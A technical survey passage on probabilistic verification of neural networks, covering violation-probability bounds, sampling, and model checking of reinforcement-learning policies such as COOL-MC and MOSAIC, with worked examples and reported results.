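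The paper by Sälzer and colleagues contains no experiments, although the review *Model checking deep neural networks* credits it with a prototype and tests on random binarized networks. Sälzer and colleagues call their approach "conceptual rather than practical". They suggest that it may be most useful for questions about a network's entire behaviour, such as whether two networks always give the same output, because the automaton represents every input-output pair.

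## The probability that a single prediction fails

Most of the 45 ACAS Xu networks violate property 2, but a yes-or-no verdict does not show how often each one does. One violates it on 0.15% of the permitted inputs and another on 2.2%. Quantitative verification computes or bounds the probability that a network violates a property on a random input. Probabilistic model checkers also compute probabilities, so they are obvious candidates for this task.

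### A Markov chain with a single step

A single prediction can be modelled as a Markov chain with three states: start, safe and violated. From start, the chain moves to violated with probability p or to safe with probability 1 − p, and then stays there. The query P=? [F violated] leads to the equation x = p·1 + (1 − p)·0, so Storm or PRISM would return p. But the engineer has to know p already to write down the chain, so the model checker computes nothing new.

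Modelling each layer as a separate step does not change this, because only the choice of input is random and every later transition has probability 1. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) gives another reason why probabilistic model checkers suit such tasks poorly. These tools can handle large systems partly because they make strong assumptions about the distributions, such as independence, but a network's inputs often depend on each other in complicated ways.

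All the difficulty is therefore in computing p. If f(x) is the probability density of the input x, then

p = ∫ f(x) dx,

where the integral runs over all inputs that violate the property. If every input in a region is equally likely, p is the volume of the violating part divided by the volume of the region.

The small network from earlier with the output y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) is simple enough to work out by hand. Let both inputs be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let any output above 3 be a violation. The inputs form a square of area 4, and each on/off pattern of the two neurons gives a linear formula for y:

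| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | y | Inputs with y > 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 4x₁ − 2x₂ | triangle with corners (0.5, −0.5), (1, −1), (1, 0.5) | 0.375 |
| negative | positive | 3x₁ − 3x₂ | triangle with corners (0.5, −0.5), (1, −1), (0, −1) | 0.25 |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ | none, because y is at most 2 | 0 |
| negative | negative | 0 | none | 0 |

The violating area is 0.625, so p = 0.625/4 = 0.15625. A larger network has far more patterns, and with more inputs the triangles become polytopes whose volumes are hard to compute.

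### Counting is harder than deciding

Deciding whether any violation exists is NP-complete. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that counting the violations on a finite grid of inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula.

The proof uses the same kind of translation from 3-SAT to networks as the NP-completeness proof, because each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input. Suppose a formula has v variables and each input of its network is 0 or 1 with probability ½. The number of solutions is then 2ᵛ times the probability that a random input meets the output condition. A fast exact method for p would therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula. Counting solutions is #P-complete even when every clause has only two variables,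 although a fast algorithm can then tell whether a solution exists.

Marzari and colleagues also give an exact algorithm that uses an ordinary verifier. The algorithm checks whether each region contains both a violating input and a safe one. If it does, the algorithm cuts the region in half and checks each half the same way. On a two-input example with a grid spacing of 0.01, it found that 8,951 of 10,201 points (87.7%) violate the property. They report that the method can't handle even moderately large networks.

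### Branch and bound for probabilities

Exact counts are often unnecessary. If an engineer only needs p to be below 1%, an upper bound of 0.8% is enough. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes such bounds with the bounding and splitting that neural network verifiers already use.

The program starts with a single box containing every permitted input, so the initial bounds on p are 0 and 1. In each round, it picks the undecided boxes with the largest probability and bounds the network's output on each of them. If the output bounds show that a whole box satisfies the property, the program subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound on p. If they show that the whole box violates the property, it adds the probability to the lower bound. Otherwise, it splits the box along one input and returns the parts to the set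 of undecided boxes.

The probability of a box is easy to compute when the inputs are independent, because it is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range. Boetius and colleagues can also handle correlated normal inputs, by starting from independent ones and adding a linear layer in front of the network to mix them.

The two-input example shows how the bounds close in. Here each round splits every undecided square into four, and the bounds on y come from bounding each neuron separately:

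| Side of the new squares | Proved safe so far | Proved violating so far | Undecided squares | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 5 | 0.0625 to 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.09375 | 10 | 0.09375 to 0.25 |

Inputs where y is exactly 3 have probability zero, so it does not matter which side they are counted on. Boetius and colleagues prove that their bounds converge to p whenever the borderline inputs have probability zero. The proof does not cover the splitting rule that worked best in their experiments, but it covers a variant that performed about as well.

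In the last round, the gap between the bounds halved while the number of undecided squares doubled. These squares lie along the boundary between safe and violating inputs, which is a line when there are two inputs. With d inputs, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so halving the gap takes roughly 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes. That is 16 times as many for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 256 times as many for nine inputs.

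Boetius and colleagues tested their program on property 2 of ACAS Xu, with all permitted inputs equally likely. They used a desktop computer without a graphics card. The exact rates come from another tool, ProVe_SLR, whose developers ran it on faster hardware:

| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
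| 4_9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5_8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

A probabilistic model checker could use such bounds as transition probabilities in a larger model. For example, if network 4_9 received 1,000 independent inputs from this distribution, the probability of at least one violation would be 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the one-hour bounds on p, this probability is between 55% and 95%. The result depends on the assumed distribution, and real encounters between aircraft are not uniformly distributed over a box.

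When only two of the five inputs vary, the method is much faster. On 125 robustness problems for one ACAS Xu network, it took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most. SpaceScanner, an earlier tool, had a reported average of 33 minutes on better hardware, but the two evaluations used different reference inputs.

The method can also check properties that involve several probabilities. Demographic parity, a fairness criterion, compares how often a network makes a favorable prediction for people in a disadvantaged group and for everyone else, and it often requires the first rate to be at least 0.8 times the second. Boetius and colleagues checked this for networks with ten hidden neurons that predict income from census data. With up to seven input variables, the program finished within 30 minutes, but with eight it exceeded the one-hour limit. For up to three variables, trying every possible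 input was faster.

With four variables, the running time hardly changed as the networks grew to 10,000 neurons. This may not carry over to harder tasks, because the larger networks were no more accurate than the small ones and may have learned equally simple boundaries.

The bounds are sound in real arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that they do not account for rounding errors in the computed probabilities.

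### More inputs

Better splitting can delay the growth in the number of boxes. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) run the network on random inputs to find roughly where the boundary lies, then choose boxes that fit around it. Their rates are not comparable with those above because they assume normally distributed inputs and check a different version of property 2, in which "clear of conflict" must not be the recommended advice.

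On nine ACAS Xu networks, Li and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differed by 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics card. ProbStar, an earlier tool for ReLU networks, left a wider gap on all nine. Ordinary branch and bound timed out after two hours, but the comparison used a basic version that always halves the longest side. The program by Boetius and colleagues chooses splits more carefully and might have done better.

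For a controller with nine inputs that lands a simulated rocket, the gaps were much larger, ranging from 0.08 to 0.65. A gap of 0.65 leaves the controller's safety almost entirely undetermined. Li and colleagues had set the program to ignore boxes with a probability below 0.001, which kept running times under a minute but limited precision. They say their method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

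With hundreds of inputs, splitting the range of a single pixel barely changes the bounds. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, therefore split on whether a neuron is on or off, as the best ordinary verifiers do. They ask whether a network gives the right answer with probability at least 0.95 when normally distributed noise is added to an input. The table shows how many problems each method decided within two minutes, using the better of the two versions of BaB-prob:

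| Networks | Inputs | Boetius and colleagues | Wang and Tsiotras |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, six hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on neurons makes probabilities harder to compute, as Boetius and colleagues had anticipated. The inputs for which a given neuron is on do not form a box, so their probability is no longer a simple product. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound if it computes these probabilities exactly, but in their experiments they estimate them by sampling. Their verdicts are therefore not proofs, although nearly all hold with more than 99.99% confidence.

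All these methods also require an exact input distribution. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how to pass probabilities known only within bounds through a network's layers and obtain sound bounds on p. The method has no implementation yet.

### Weighted model integration

The hand calculation with two triangles was a simple case of weighted model integration. The general method starts from a logical formula that can contain linear inequalities and yes-or-no variables. A solver lists every consistent way of making the conditions true or false. Each combination describes a polytope, and the program integrates a weight function over it and adds the results.

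In the example, the conditions were the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and whether y exceeds 3. The weight was constant. If large values of x₁ are instead more common, with density (1 + x₁)/4, the violating triangles stay the same, but their probabilities become 0.171875 and 0.09375, so p rises to about 0.27.

An advantage of Morettin and colleagues' approach is that it works for random forests as well as ReLU networks, and the input distribution can itself be a model learned from data. They trained a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of eight neurons to predict, with 90% accuracy, whether a person earns more than $35,000, and computed several properties exactly. Higher values of any input should never make a high income less likely, but for one input the network broke this rule in about 20% of the input space. A second network, trained on data in which women earned less per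 hour, learned to discriminate even though sex was not one of its inputs.

These networks are tiny, and Morettin and colleagues describe scaling to larger ones as an open challenge. The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and integrating over each polytope gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

### Sampling

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw random inputs, run the network on each and count the violations. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of samples n that is always enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed rate is within ε of p if

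n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.01, so n = 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. The samples only have to be independent and come from the right distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same bound for recurrent networks.

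Sampling is hard to beat when a statistical answer is acceptable. For ACAS Xu network 4_9, branch and bound took an hour to compute guaranteed bounds 0.21 percentage points apart. Sampling needs at most 2.6 million samples to estimate the probability within 0.1 points either way at 99% confidence, and an ordinary computer can run them in about a minute.

The results of Wang and Tsiotras are harder to justify, because their verdicts are statistical anyway. About 50,000 samples would estimate the probability to within 0.01 at 99.99% confidence, which is enough to decide every problem in which the true probability is more than 0.02 away from 0.95. A graphics card can run most of their networks on that many inputs within seconds. Wang and Tsiotras compare their tool only with other analytical methods, not with sampling.

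Sampling works much less well for rare failures. As in the random tests of learned automata, n samples all miss a failure rate of p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/p, so n samples without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that p is at most about 3/n:

| Failure rate to rule out | Samples needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
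| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

A single failure among the samples raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Hoeffding's formula requires even more samples, because n grows with the inverse square of the error. Estimating p to within one in a million at 99% confidence would take 2.6 trillion samples. Sampling cannot show that p is exactly zero, but a neural network verifier can sometimes prove this in seconds.

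### Sampling on large networks

Early quantitative tools counted violations in binarized networks. One of them, NPAQ, could handle about 50,000 parameters. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) used sampling to handle much larger networks. Its tool, PROVERO, decides whether p is below a threshold θ rather than estimating p. The answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ unless p lies in a narrow band just above θ.

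PROVERO saves samples by testing easy hypotheses first. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the band is 0.001 wide, and the true failure rate p is 0.3. A few thousand samples are enough to show that p is above, say, 0.25, and therefore above the threshold. PROVERO needs 4,246 samples here at 99% confidence, while Baluta and colleagues calculate that plain estimation would need over 55 million. Their formula for plain estimation overstates the number needed, however, since Hoeffding's bound would require about 11 million. PROVERO has to narrow its hypotheses only when p is close to the threshold.

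PROVERO was tested on 38 image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. For a threshold of 0.001, it needed an average of around 650,000 samples and roughly half an hour per image on three of the five large networks. ERAN, a leading verifier at the time, timed out on all five.

The two tools check different properties, and the difference matters because an attacker needs only one adversarial example and can search for it. Still, Baluta and colleagues found that networks and images with few adversarial examples also tended to resist attacks. They measured the largest change to an image that kept the proportion of adversarial examples below the threshold, and compared it with the smallest change a standard attack needed. The average correlation between the two was 0.86. PROVERO is therefore useful for comparing networks, but it does not rule out an attack on any of them.

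*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with the bounds that verifiers compute. It uses samples to estimate the range of values inside the network, then computes the usual linear bounds from these narrower ranges. The method increased the certified amount of noise by up to 3.31 times compared with related methods, at a confidence of at least 99%. It also gave answers for some competition problems that ordinary verifiers could not solve.

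### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for its weights instead of fixed values, so the same input can give different outputs. Suppose the output is max(0, w·x), where x lies between 0 and 1 and w is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. If the output must not exceed 1.2, the property holds for every x exactly when w is at most 1.2, which has a probability of about 0.977. Boetius and colleagues point out that real networks are much harder because they usually have far more weights than inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs but 13,305 parameters, so if its weights were random, computing the probability would require integrating over thousands of dimensions. Sampling can still estimate how often a random prediction fails, by drawing new weights and a new input each time. Estimating the probability that the network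 is safe on a whole region also requires a verifier to check the region for each sampled set of weights.

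## Neural policies in environments with finitely many states

A network that plays a game or schedules repairs makes many decisions in a row, and each decision affects the inputs it receives later. The environment is in some state, the network picks an action for that state, and the environment moves at random to a new state. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. The environment supplies the states and random transitions that a single prediction lacks, so the network only has to serve as the policy.

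Checking each decision separately is not enough in a closed loop. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still cause an accident through errors that accumulate. (Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes.)

### From a policy to a Markov chain

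If the environment is an MDP with finitely many states and the network always picks the same action in the same state, a program can build the resulting Markov chain in four steps:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Run the network on that state to get an action.
3. Look up the action in the MDP and add the possible next states to the chain, with their probabilities.
4. Do the same for every new state until none are left.

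Storm or PRISM can then check PCTL properties of the chain.

Suppose a robot has to cross a small grid, with cells 1, 2 and 3 in the top row and cells 4, 5 and 6 directly below them. It starts in cell 4, its goal is cell 6, and there is water below the bottom row. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot slips one cell down, which from the bottom row means into the water. The program queries a trained network and gets these results:

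| Cell | Network's action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | up | cell 1 (0.9) or water (0.1) |
| 1 | right | cell 2 (0.9) or cell 4 (0.1) |
| 2 | down | cell 5 (1) |
| 5 | right | cell 6 (0.9) or water (0.1) |

The robot stops at the goal or in the water, so the chain is complete with six states. Cell 3 is unreachable under this policy, and the program never queries the network there. If xᵢ is the probability of reaching the goal from cell i, then

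x₅ = 0.9
x₂ = x₅
x₁ = 0.9·x₂ + 0.1·x₄
x₄ = 0.9·x₁

Substituting gives x₁ = 0.81 + 0.09·x₁, so x₁ is about 0.890 and x₄ about 0.801. The property P≥0.8 [F goal] therefore holds by a narrow margin.

The best policy for this grid reaches the goal with probability 0.881. It differs from the network only in cell 2, where it moves right instead of down. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a more extreme case, in which a network agrees with an expert in every state but one, where the network's action leads into a hole. Such a network would score almost perfectly on an accuracy test and still perform badly.

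The program runs the network without analysing its layers. A deeper network makes each query slower, but the number of queries depends only on how many states are reachable. Rounding errors and unusual activation functions cause no difficulty as long as the deployed network computes the same outputs as the one queried. The action must depend only on the current state, so for a recurrent network the state would also have to include the network's memory.

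### COOL-MC

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that builds such chains and passes them to Storm. They tested it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, using networks with three or four layers of 128 or 512 neurons. These are some of the results:

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | under 1 s |
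| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 s | under 1 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

The environments are simple. James Bond, for example, is a version of an Atari game reduced to images of 3 by 6 pixels. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. The trained network fell into the water with probability 0.18. The lowest probability any policy can achieve is 3/17, or about 0.176.

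Policies vary widely in how much they shrink the model. The taxi's chain has 34 times fewer states than its MDP. In collision avoidance, an agent and two obstacles move around a grid, and a 10 × 10 grid allows 100³ = 1,000,000 arrangements. The chain contains all of them, but the policy removes the choice between four actions, which cuts the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the chain. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the chain was too large. Building the chain took about 3 milliseconds per state on the 10 × 10 grid, and a larger network would have increased this time but not the number of states.

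### Networks that choose at random

Many training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action and then picks one at random. The 2022 version of COOL-MC always took the most likely action instead. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action that the network might choose and weight the transitions accordingly:

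P(s, s′) = Σ over actions a of π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in state s. If in cell 4 the robot's network chose up with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, the next state would be cell 1 with probability 0.63, cell 5 with probability 0.27, and water with probability 0.1.

The difference reversed one result in Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. The probability of ever being hit was 0 when the player took the most likely action in every state, and 1 when it chose actions at random from the same network. With no time limit, even a small risk at each step can make an eventual hit certain.

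The more accurate model also required more computation. The chain for Crazy Climber grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states, and the total time rose from 146 to 1,313 seconds. In all four tests, the random policy could reach every state of the MDP, as expected, because such networks usually give every action at least a tiny probability. Storm checked the full MDP for Crazy Climber in 0.4 seconds because it didn't have to query the network. But the result, a maximum collision probability of 1, is a bound over all policies and gives no information about the trained one.

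### Bridges and patients

Later work with COOL-MC moved from games to models of practical problems. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a network to maintain three bridges over 20 years with a limited budget. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9, and each year the network chooses no action, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge. The MDP has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions. The chain for the trained network has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds.

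Under the network's policy, the probability that a bridge fails within the 20-year plan was 3.55%, compared with 0 under the best policy. To find out why, Gross altered the network's input so that it always indicated the last four years of the plan, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. The network had apparently learned to save money on repairs near the end, because failures after year 20 did not affect its reward. The average reward during training would not have revealed this.

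*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses an existing model of intensive care based on about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states, most of which represent groups of similar patients, and 25 actions, each a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Storm computed a survival probability of 0.633 under the worst policy and 0.8751 under the best. The trained network also reached 0.8751, which is not surprising because it first learned to imitate an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and later training replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one.

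In 93.4% of the states, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours affected the network's choice more than any other input. Gross suspects that the network follows earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition, and might therefore fail on new patients. Another possible explanation is that the network only had to tell 716 fixed descriptions of patients apart, and the fluid amount was a convenient way to do it.

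Storm could solve the full MDP in both studies, so neither needed a neural network to find a good policy. They show what the method can reveal about a network but do not test it on problems too large for ordinary model checking. Another 2026 paper titled *COOL-MC* applies the tool to ordering blood platelets. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines model checking with an analysis of which neurons are active together.

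### Sampling runs instead of building the chain

When the chain is too large to store, a program can simulate it instead. Statistical model checking generates many random runs and counts how many satisfy the property, which gives an estimate with a confidence interval. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, note that the method's memory use does not grow with the number of states, so it can handle models with billions of states.

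*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to neural policies, and *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) added larger experiments. (Timo Gros and Dennis Gross, who developed COOL-MC, are different people.) At each step of a run, the simulator gets an action from the network and draws the next state from the MDP. If that action is not allowed, the run stalls, and researchers can measure how often this happens. In the bridge study, the simulator replaced such an action with the first allowed one, so the results apply to the network combined with this rule.

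Sampling can take more computation than building the chain. By the bound for single predictions, estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes up to about 18,400 runs. For the bridges, that could require 368,000 network queries, compared with 27,856 for the complete chain. Storm also computed that the network exhausts its budget with a probability of about 1.2 in a million, and detecting this by sampling would take millions of runs. Sampling is the better choice when there are far more reachable states than the runs would visit.

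### Racetrack

The experiments by Gros and colleagues use Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car must drive on a grid from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the network can change the horizontal and the vertical speed each by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the action fails and the velocity stays the same. If a car with velocity (2, 0) tries to add (0, 1), it moves by (2, 1) with probability 0.8 and by (2, 0) with probability 0.2.

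The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their 15 inputs included the car's position, its velocity and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. The researchers estimated the probability of crashing or reaching the goal when starting at rest from each cell of the map, and displayed the results as heat maps.

On the smallest of the three maps, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over large areas. On one of these two, a map of 30 by 33 cells, the researchers also raised the probability of a failed action to 0.5. To separate the network's mistakes from unavoidable bad luck, they computed the best possible results with the model checker mcsta. The network matched these results only near the goal.

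The heat maps also showed problems that the average reward, the usual measure of training progress, did not. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training on the 30 by 33 map, the average reward rose slightly, but in one area near the start the probability of reaching the goal dropped below 0.25. On a ring-shaped map, a network that began every training round at the start line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part. Starting each round from a random cell fixed this.

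To test larger models, Gros and colleagues divided each cell of the 30 by 33 map into up to 25 smaller ones. The largest version had almost 150 million states, about 50 times as many as the chain that COOL-MC could not handle. The time per starting cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, mainly because the runs became longer. The number of runs depended more on the quality of the network than on the size of the map. Poor networks crash almost every time and good ones almost never do, so both need few runs, while those in between need the most. Each query took between 1 and 4 milliseconds.

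Covering every starting cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling experiments used 158,377 hours of processing time in total. The heat maps also leave out most of the states, because the car can pass through each cell at many different speeds. A sampled run includes these states only if the network reaches them.

### The model and the real environment

The main objection to both methods is that their results hold only for the modelled environment. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that deep statistical model checking requires an executable formal model of the decision problem. Such a model is often unavailable or inaccurate. The deterioration rates in the bridge study are partly invented. The sepsis model uses treatment records from 2001 to 2012, and its designers warn against using it to guide medical practice. COOL-MC also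 lets users train a network in one environment and check it in another without proving that the two match.

A small error in the environment model can change the result. If the robot in the grid example slips with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, its probability of reaching the goal falls from 0.80 to 0.61 with the same network.

In the bridge study, Gross replies that a small model can still help to debug a network trained in a larger environment, because faults such as neglecting repairs near the end come from the network and may appear in other environments too. This is a reasonable argument for using the method to find faults, which engineers can then look for in a more realistic simulator. It does not justify trusting a low failure probability, because that probability depends on the accuracy of the model's numbers.

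Another reply is to check the same network in several versions of the model, as Gros and colleagues did with a more slippery road. An interval MDP can cover a range of probabilities at once. Both methods protect against wrong probabilities, but not against events the model leaves out. For example, Racetrack has no other traffic, so changing the slipperiness cannot show how the network would react to another car.

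## Neural controllers in environments with continuous states

COOL-MC runs the network on every reachable state, which is impossible if there are infinitely many, as there may be when the state includes a height or a speed that can be any real number. The method still works from a single starting state for a limited number of steps if each step has only a few random outcomes. With two outcomes per step, seven steps lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 states. But engineers usually want a guarantee for a range of starting states, which contains infinitely many, each with its own Markov chain.

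The usual way to handle continuous states is an abstraction, which divides the state space into finitely many regions, called cells, and treats each cell as one state of an MDP. Rounding the states is not a good alternative. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, listed every state to three decimal places and found that going beyond six steps took more than five hours. Checking the rounded states also proves nothing about the values in between.

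### From states to cells

Suppose a drone crashes if its height falls below 1 m. Its network chooses "climb" when the height is below 2.5 m and "descend" otherwise. Descending lowers the drone by 0.5 m. Climbing raises it by 0.5 m with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a gust pushes it down by 0.5 m instead.

Let each cell be one metre high. A neural network verifier bounds the network's outputs over a whole cell to find out which actions are possible there. The program then works out which cells each action can lead to:

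| Cell | Possible action | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m | climb | with probability 0.9: 1–2 m or 2–3 m; with probability 0.1: crash or 1–2 m |
| 2–3 m | climb | with probability 0.9: 2–3 m or 3–4 m; with probability 0.1: 1–2 m or 2–3 m |
| 2–3 m | descend | 1–2 m or 2–3 m |
| 3–4 m | descend | 2–3 m or 3–4 m |

Wherever the table leaves something open, the model checker assumes the worst. Let Pₖ(c) be its bound on the probability of a crash within k steps from cell c. Then

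Pₖ(c) = max over possible actions of Σ pᵢ · (largest Pₖ₋₁ among the possible next cells for outcome i),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. From the 1–2 m cell, the bound is 0.1 for one step and 0.1 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.19 for two. From the 2–3 m cell, the worst case is that the drone descends into the 1–2 m cell, so the bound for three steps is also 0.19.

The true probability is at most 0.001, because a crash within three steps would take three gusts in a row. The bound is much higher partly because the MDP allows the network to descend at 2.2 m, where it would actually climb, since another height in the same cell leads to descent. The MDP also allows the drone to drop a whole cell per step, although it actually moves only half a metre. Half-metre cells remove both errors and give a bound of exactly 0.001, but they happen to match the drone's movements. With more realistic dynamics, smaller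 cells reduce the errors without eliminating them.

The errors can only make the bound too high, because the real behaviour is always among the options in the MDP and the bound is the maximum over all of them. A low bound therefore proves that the controller is safe in the modelled environment, but a high one could mean either that the controller is dangerous or that the cells are too large.

### MOSAIC

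*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this idea to controllers with faulty hardware. Its tool, MOSAIC, requires a known environment in which the faults are the only source of randomness. In the experiments, the faulty hardware carried out each action twice with probability 0.2.

MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses a given action and positive elsewhere. It then bounds this output over boxes of states and halves any box where the sign is uncertain, as branch and bound does for single predictions. For the drone's "climb" action, the added layer could compute x − 2.5, where x is the height. This lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in the 2–3 m cell, so MOSAIC would split the cell at 2.5 m, and each half would become a separate choice in the MDP.

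MOSAIC computes where each half can move to and adds the resulting box as a new state, instead of using a fixed grid. This would also give the exact answer for the drone, but the number of boxes can grow with every step. PRISM computes the maximum failure probability of the finished MDP, and MOSAIC then splits starting regions with high bounds and repeats the analysis for them.

Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 neurons on two standard control tasks: balancing a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, and balancing a pole on a moving cart, which has four state variables. Both analyses covered seven steps. The pendulum's MDP had about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. The cart's MDP had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. In the standard versions of these tasks, a step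 lasts 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.02 seconds for the cart, so seven steps cover only 0.35 and 0.14 seconds.

For some starting regions of the pendulum, the upper bound was zero, which proves that the controller cannot fail within seven steps from there. Refinement enlarged this safe area. MOSAIC computes no lower bounds, however, so a region with a high bound may be dangerous or may just need to be divided into smaller boxes.

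### Policies that choose at random

If a network chooses its actions at random, the probability of each action can vary within a cell. A car's network might accelerate with probability 0.2 in one part of the cell and 0.5 in another. An ordinary MDP could cover this by letting the worst action happen every time, but the resulting bound would be much too high. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses interval MDPs, which keep the range of each action's probability, here 0.2 to 0.5.

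To solve an interval MDP, the model checker has to find the worst probabilities that lie within the intervals and sum to one. Suppose a cell has three possible successors:

| Next cell | Probability of failure from there | Allowed transition probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.05 |
| Near the edge | 0.3 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6 |

The checker first gives each successor its lower bound, which uses 0.82 of the total probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.18 to the most dangerous successors first, with 0.03 going to the crash and 0.15 to the cell near the edge. The worst-case failure probability is 0.05·1 + 0.35·0.3 + 0.6·0.1 = 0.215.

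Narrow intervals for single-step probabilities can become wide over many steps. If the probability of failing in each step lies between 0.02 and 0.05, the probability of failing within ten steps lies between 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18 and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. After 50 steps, the range is 0.64 to 0.92. Proving that the ten-step probability is below 0.2 would require a single-step upper bound below 0.022, which leaves almost no room for uncertainty if the true value is 0.02.

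To bound the action probabilities in a cell, Bacci and Parker use mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the neuron is on or off. The solver Gurobi then finds the highest and lowest score that the network can give each action in the cell. An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. (The formula in the paper replaces each competing action's lowest score with one minus that score. This is probably a misprint, since it could give an upper bound that is too low.)

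If an action's probability varies too much within a cell, the program splits the cell. It runs the network on 1,000 random points to choose where to cut. The cells can be rectangles, octagons, or other polyhedra whose sides follow a fixed set of directions, called a template. The program can need far fewer cells if these directions match the boundaries between the network's actions. In one example, it needed 450 rectangles or 334 octagons, but only 25 polyhedra with a custom template.

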